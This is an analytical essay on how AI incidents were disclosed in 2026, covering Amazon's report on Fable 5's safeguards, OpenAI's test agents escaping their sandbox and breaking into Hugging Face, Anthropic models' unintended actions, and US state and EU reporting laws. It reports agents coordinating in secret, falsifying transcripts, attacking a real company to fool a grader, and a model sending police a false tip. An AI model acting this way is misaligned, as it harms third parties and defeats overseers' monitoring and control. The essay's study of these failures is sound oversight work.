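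If the flaws were already known, defenders had nothing new to patch because of this report. A warning would have been useful to other developers, whose safeguards might have had the same weakness, but the published accounts don't mention one. The shutdown hurt defenders. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight.

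### Whether confidentiality made the response faster

Amazon's private report led to a government order in about a day. AISI had publicly announced a finding on 9 June that sounds at least as serious, and no order followed for three days. AISI's work may have played a part in the decision, but the contrast suggests that a private report to the right person can move a government faster than a public one.

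Jassy's position probably mattered more than the confidentiality. He headed one of the world's largest companies and was already on the phone to the White House, and officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. An independent researcher with a worse finding would not have had that access. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, safeguard failures are usually found through schemes that pay outsiders to report them and through tests by bodies such as AISI and CAISI. These findings go mainly to the developer, which can fix a weakness but may also dismiss it, as the administration accused Anthropic of doing. An intake office would give other people some of the access that Jassy had.

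The quick shutdown also left little time to check Amazon's report. For almost three weeks, the shutdown protected against any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, including undiscovered ones. But if other models could already do what Amazon had reported, the shutdown did little to limit attackers. Two more days of testing might have shown whether a narrower measure would have been enough.

### Whether the next finder will stay silent

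Amazon's experience could discourage others from reporting weaknesses to government, and a company in the same position might tell only the developer. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

Developers have a stronger reason to be cautious. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but it decides which ones are significant, and it now knows that one report can take its best model off the market. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that a firm in this position will search less hard for problems. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that experts also fear developers will avoid punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on.

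Anthropic, at least, has shown little sign of going silent since the shutdown. It opened the reporting programme for Fable 5, which AI Frontiers attributes to pressure from the shutdown, and its July review of its own tests found three intrusions. But Anthropic was under close scrutiny and had reason to look cooperative. Other companies may have reacted differently, and nobody can count any reports they decided not to make.

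A harsh response could also encourage unreliable reports. If companies can get a competitor's product removed within a day by calling officials, they have a reason to exaggerate what they find. This motive doesn't fit Amazon well, given its stake in Anthropic, but the other companies that called officials remain unidentified.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted the intake office to make sure that companies sharing test results didn't risk regulatory liability, leaked trade secrets or damage to their reputation. A government can't promise to leave a dangerous model online because its maker was honest about it, but it can publish in advance what would justify a shutdown and explain its reasons afterwards, so that companies can predict what an honest report will lead to. In June 2026, companies had little basis for such a prediction. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above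 would have to go through the administration, but the official's published remarks include no method for measuring that level. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

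## The attack on Hugging Face: how an incident came to light

Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5 before any known attack had used it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came before any such report, and it took the developer a week to find out that its own models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting known software flaws. Agents running on two of the models escaped the test environment onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

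### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut the agents off on 13 July. It told the public three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents running on an unknown model. The company advised users to replace their access tokens, which programs use like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, including the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

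On 17 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible.

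| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an unauthorised message board and reaches the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing OpenAI's network | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
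| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public learns of the attack, but not whose models were involved |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19 July | An alert goes off at OpenAI | OpenAI learns that agents have attacked its own systems |
| 20 July | The companies compare credentials | Both learn that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
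| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | The public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account | Defenders learn how the attack on its servers worked |
| 5 August | OpenAI speaks at Black Hat, a security conference | The public learns that the behaviour began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public learns of the missed warnings, the number of agents and their main motive |

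Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server. It isn't clear when they found it, but if they had it by 17 July and had told OpenAI, the company could have recognised its own machine three days earlier. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of one of its computing clusters.

Hugging Face wrote in its notice that it had extracted indicators of compromise, but it didn't list any. Security specialists had criticised Anthropic for the same omission in 2025. Hugging Face had a better reason, since its investigation was only a few days old. But OpenAI read the notice, and only OpenAI could have recognised the server as its own if the indicators had been listed.

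OpenAI told the public within about a day of understanding what had happened, whereas Anthropic had taken two months to announce the 2025 espionage campaign. But whatever the law required, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and now knew who was behind it. Other victims may not notice an attack. OpenAI's admission almost certainly prompted Anthropic's July review, and the intrusions found in that review became public only because Anthropic looked for them and reported them.

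### How the story changed

OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary on 21 July, and over the next five weeks it and others revised several of them.

Early accounts gave little idea of how many agents had taken part. Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, while OpenAI mentioned "a combination of OpenAI models" without giving a number. The figures came on 26 August from the outside investigation by the evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

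OpenAI also had to clarify which models were involved. It had first named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and the latter sounded like its next product. A week later it explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. The August report added that a third model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The earlier assurance was still accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, but many readers had probably taken it more broadly.

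The explanation of the motive changed the most. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had no need to steal them, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But the agents believed that the program grading the test would also check how they had obtained their answers. According to their written reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

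A developer that relied on the first explanation might try to prevent a repeat by keeping test solutions off the internet, but that would not remove the motive the investigators found. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the investigators' report, describes the agents' efforts to fool the grader but still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack.

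One update was immediately useful to other companies. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used internally. OpenAI didn't name the software at first because its maker was still working on a patch. On 28 July, OpenAI identified it as JFrog's Artifactory. Willison (2026) noted that day that the release notes for a new version listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Any organisation that ran Artifactory could now install the new version. Ordinary coordinated disclosure worked here even though the wider account of the incident was still incomplete.

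Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revisions like these don't count against early reporting, provided the company dates them. A silent change would be a failure, because readers could no longer tell what the company had known at the time. OpenAI dated its updates and left its original text in place below them.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's first statement described an escape that happened in July. At Black Hat, its staff disclosed that agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. The August report also described what OpenAI's employees had noticed at the time.

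In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board. They advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity then overloaded the service, and on 5 July security staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the known routes and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

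Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary that they "should have".

The most useful disclosure would have been between OpenAI's own employees. According to the report, the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although others in the company had known about the board for weeks. Rules requiring disclosure to outsiders wouldn't have helped much, since a company can't report what its responsible staff don't know. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must be told, who must respond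 and who can stop a test. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident to recognise the behaviour seen in it. But no such monitoring covered these tests at the time, so even a weaker version might have helped.

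### Two companies' reports

Hugging Face published its technical account two weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI published its own a month later. In the meantime, people in the industry pressed OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and that the company promised a technical report the next day but gave no date. When Hugging Face's 23-page account came out, OpenAI contributed an update of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026).

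In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's eventual report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, though longer at 37 pages. Hugging Face had included lines of code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's report was almost entirely prose, with a table of events at the end. It also left out the prompt the agents had received, and OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about this.

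The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI. Its report describes the attack step by step and the flaws the agents used, and the accompanying summary quotes many of their messages and much of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also supplied some of the missing information about the prompt. They reported that each agent was told to use one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents therefore knew that they were breaking the rules of the test.

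The companies also had different evidence. Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruder did on its servers, but not why. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning and of what they did before reaching Hugging Face. A full account needed both, which is one reason the later reports could correct the earlier ones.

Defenders could use Hugging Face's account directly. Elastic, a security software company, matched each stage of the attack to a rule that its customers could switch on to detect similar behaviour. Elastic was promoting its own product, and it said its existing rules already covered these behaviours, so the account mostly helped customers decide which rules to use. Even so, the account was more useful to defenders than Anthropic's 2025 espionage report.

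Hugging Face's first notice also reported that when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and advised other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users and encouraged other defenders to apply.

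### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

They had unusually good access in some respects. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request the data they wanted.

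The original plan was a single two-day visit. Through the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out that this sample was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much larger set. To check the new set, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. With only the first sample, the team would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of what was relevant.

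Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although the cases they found were easy to spot.

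The agreement with OpenAI limited the team's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the team reviewed came from the last week of that period. It excluded the message boards of May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans for improvement. As a result, the public has only OpenAI's account of why it missed the warnings, the subject on which it had the most to lose. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

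METR had recently proposed a broader set of questions for investigations of this kind, including whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern. The agreement left that question out, and it became important in November, when California sued.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 in the public version, so they had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. In return, the investigators could say whether the cuts mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they had marked.

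Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if the team hadn't needed other developers' goodwill.

The investigators consider the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and objected to the company taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash. The commenter thought legislators should consider requiring this after serious incidents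 if companies won't offer it voluntarily.

The criticism of the terms is fair, but the visit corrected the public explanation of the motive and gave the first detailed account of how hundreds of agents had organised themselves, neither of which OpenAI's early statements had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reached a more worried conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), which describes the attack as a major warning that might be the last one people get.

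### What outside assessors should publish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes making such visits routine. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. Regulators already inspect on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

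The proposal sets out four options for what the public learns afterwards:

- nothing about the review
- a statement that it took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report

The Hugging Face case shows why it matters how much detail a company publishes. If OpenAI had announced only that METR and Redwood had visited, readers might have assumed that the visitors had checked its safeguards, which were out of scope. A summary could have given the number of agents and the motive, but readers needed the detailed 91-page report to learn that an AI model had done much of the reading and that OpenAI had defined the period under review.

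Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so a company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

| | Recommended in the proposal | The visits to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Six days over three visits |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least quarterly | One detailed report |
| What the company may remove | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Any non-public information |
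| Statement on whether the cuts matter | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up by the company | A public plan for adopting the recommendations | OpenAI's own plan, which the investigators could not assess |

Continuous assessment might have helped before July. An evaluator who examined OpenAI's monitoring in May or June could have discovered that it didn't cover the hacking tests. METR found weaknesses in monitoring at Anthropic. However, an evaluator might have missed the message board, since OpenAI's own leaders missed it.

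Companies have reasons to resist, since evaluators may see trade secrets or find wrongdoing that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. The proposal suggests agreeing in advance on redactions and what happens if a court or regulator demands the evaluators' information. It would also have evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

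The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have now committed to embedded assessments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's November pilot covers its safeguards and monitoring, which investigators could not examine in the summer investigation.

### More than 80 losses of control

State officials began to act on the disclosures within two weeks of OpenAI's admission. In a letter dated 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, "based on facts already in the public record", and asked it to preserve its documents (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

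OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings two days after Alabama's announcement, even though the legal threat could give a company's lawyers reason to advise against openness. The threat may have affected what OpenAI left out, but the account still included facts that a prosecutor or plaintiff would want. By then, OpenAI had also promised a report and was under pressure from its own industry to deliver it.

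According to California's lawsuit of 16 November, the Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint describes unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so even the state may not know how serious most of them were.

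A reader of OpenAI's 28 July update would not have guessed that the total would exceed 80. The company said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements may be true. A loss of control could include minor events that involved no credentials, such as an agent opening a website it wasn't supposed to reach, and OpenAI may have found many of the cases after July.

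Without dates, descriptions and a definition of losing control, outsiders can learn little about the danger from the total. Eighty lapses that OpenAI stopped immediately would be less worrying than five intrusions that nobody noticed for a week. Outsiders also can't tell whether incidents became more common as the models improved, or whether OpenAI just got better at finding them.

The state's account of how OpenAI learned about the attack is also incomplete. In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI, by its own account, became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, the day before the two companies made the connection. This helps OpenAI only a little, because the alert came six days after the attack had ended and concerned different activity. The on-call staff's decision on 27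 June to let the test continue gives the state better evidence for its claim that the attack was foreseeable.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It also said that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

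There is some evidence for the second claim. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of agents from other companies setting up their own message boards. But this doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from the state. If other developers do have the same problem, a description of each of the 80 cases would help them search their own records for the same failures, as Anthropic did in July after learning of just one.

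## Incident reporting laws tested on real incidents

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell the public about the Hugging Face attack, but it did. California has required AI developers to report their most serious incidents to the state since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. All three laws define such an incident narrowly, and a California official found that the attack fell outside the definition.

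### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. A critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
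2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

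The threshold for a catastrophe is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. California's law counts such harm only if it has certain causes, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control.

Most hacking injures nobody, so the first three categories exclude almost every incident a security team would want to hear about. If a gang stole a model that writes zero-day exploits, these laws wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 wouldn't count either. It caused no known injuries, and the fourth category requires the model to deceive its developer, but in this case the attackers deceived the model, Claude.

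### The Hugging Face attack

The attack hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's three elements in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

They weren't sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had got past restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might have just been using every means available, and nothing published by then showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood Research have since found that agents falsified parts of some transcripts and attacked Hugging Face mainly to fool the program grading them. OpenAI could still argue that a grading program is not a safety control, but a falsified record of an agent's actions makes the agent harder to monitor.

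The incident probably satisfies the second element, the setting. The law excludes only evaluations meant to draw out the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

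A material increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to show. Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and that an attack with little financial loss and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. But hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control together, and the law lists loss of control as a route to catastrophe. The law doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is material, so either side could win this argument.

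Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigators' findings about falsified transcripts, which were the best evidence of deception, came out 16 days later, so the state judged the attack without them unless OpenAI had shared them privately.

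A company would face the same difficulty. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, when the outside investigators had barely started. To decide whether it had to report, OpenAI would have needed to know whether its agents had been deceptive and how much they had increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to help answer such questions, so a law shouldn't require the answers first.

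A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every security incident they are involved in. That limit makes sense for ordinary break-ins, in which the AI company is the victim, but it is less justified for an attack by the company's own models on someone else.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. He later told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if Governor Gavin Newsom hadn't vetoed it in 2024. SB 1047 listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable event. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument about the third element. The bill's yearly outside audits might have helped more, since an auditor could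 have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the attack.

### A false tip about a murder

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 were much less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
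- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool that fetches web pages

Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world effect. It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but some details came out. In one test, Anthropic had asked its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything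 destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department still objected, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

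In another test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them.

None of this comes close to being a critical safety incident. Nobody was injured, and a false tip that landed in a spam folder doesn't demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. The deception doesn't fit the fourth category either, because the model misled the police, not Anthropic. The link-shortening is the nearest match because it got around a limit Anthropic set, but a workaround isn't necessarily a deception. Claude Haiku 4.5 may not even be a frontier model, which SB 53 defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.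 California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

A reporting law that excluded one spam tip would be working as intended. But Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions into outside organisations' systems that Anthropic also disclosed in July and September, or further incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

A reporting deadline would hardly have shortened the 81-day delay that the police objected to, because Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic detected it in late September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* confirms, and published its report two days later.

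California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If the law had covered the false tip, Anthropic would have had until early or mid-October to report it and could have met the deadline. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline like New York's, but even a report within 72 hours would have reached the state only in late September or the first days of October.

Anthropic's first search did not find all of its more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three intrusions it announced on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million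 transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case of similar severity.

In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress pointed out that one of the intrusions had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's admission. They saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. Nobody can prove what would have happened without OpenAI's disclosure, but the dates support their view.

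A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also has no effect on a company that never looks for incidents. Anthropic had four intrusions to report because it searched for them, while a developer that kept no transcripts could truthfully say it had discovered none. Polinsky and Shavell's model of product risks predicts that mandatory disclosure discourages firms from looking for risks, and a reporting law with no duty to monitor leaves that incentive in place.

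### What the laws require

Besides sharing a definition, the three state laws all require frontier developers to report incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Illinois has the strictest checks, since its largest developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

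The European Union's AI Act has its own reporting duty, and a code of practice fills in the details.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
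| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
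| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No, but the code calls for outside testing of many models |

California's 24-hour warning goes to the police or another authority that can deal with the danger, and the ordinary report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The ordinary report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

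LaRoche mainly criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A two-sentence summary of the Hugging Face attack could have satisfied California's requirements. The public learned of the missed warnings and the agents' motive from transcripts and logs that OpenAI had kept and chose to share.

The public has no right to see the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public can submit their own reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face itself could have reported the attack. Cal OES has to review reports from developers but may ignore those from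 anyone else.

### The European deadlines

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no number of days for these providers, but the code of practice does. Its deadlines for a first report are:

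- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

The developer then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also report harm that it thinks its model is reasonably likely to have caused, even before it has proof.

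The code is far more useful for cybersecurity than the state laws because its five-day category doesn't require an injury. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to file a first report on the Hugging Face attack by 25 July. A final report would also have had to analyse the cause, which the California form doesn't require.

The code has the same problem with late discovery, because the reporting clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. It is also uncertain how far the rules cover models used only inside a company. The Act mainly regulates models that developers place on the European market, and the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. OpenAI could have argued that the prototype was exempt, although that argument would have been harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved.

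A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Incident reports reach the state only after something has gone wrong, so SB 53 adds a second channel for reporting risks that haven't yet caused harm.

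Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and tells the office about. The summaries are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, which limits what the state can learn. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires a report only when a company assesses a risk, and sets no minimum standards for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess risks badly or not at all. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, tries to supply such a standard and is meant to satisfy the requirements of California, New York and the EU code at once. Under the guide, a developer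 would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house, arguing that this use was safe. Details about possible threats from the developer's own staff would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

Even a good summary may not reach anyone who can act on it. California's law allows the state to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information about national security threats, which the federal government would have to respond to.

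### California's first annual report

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must describe the incidents in aggregate and omit names and anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

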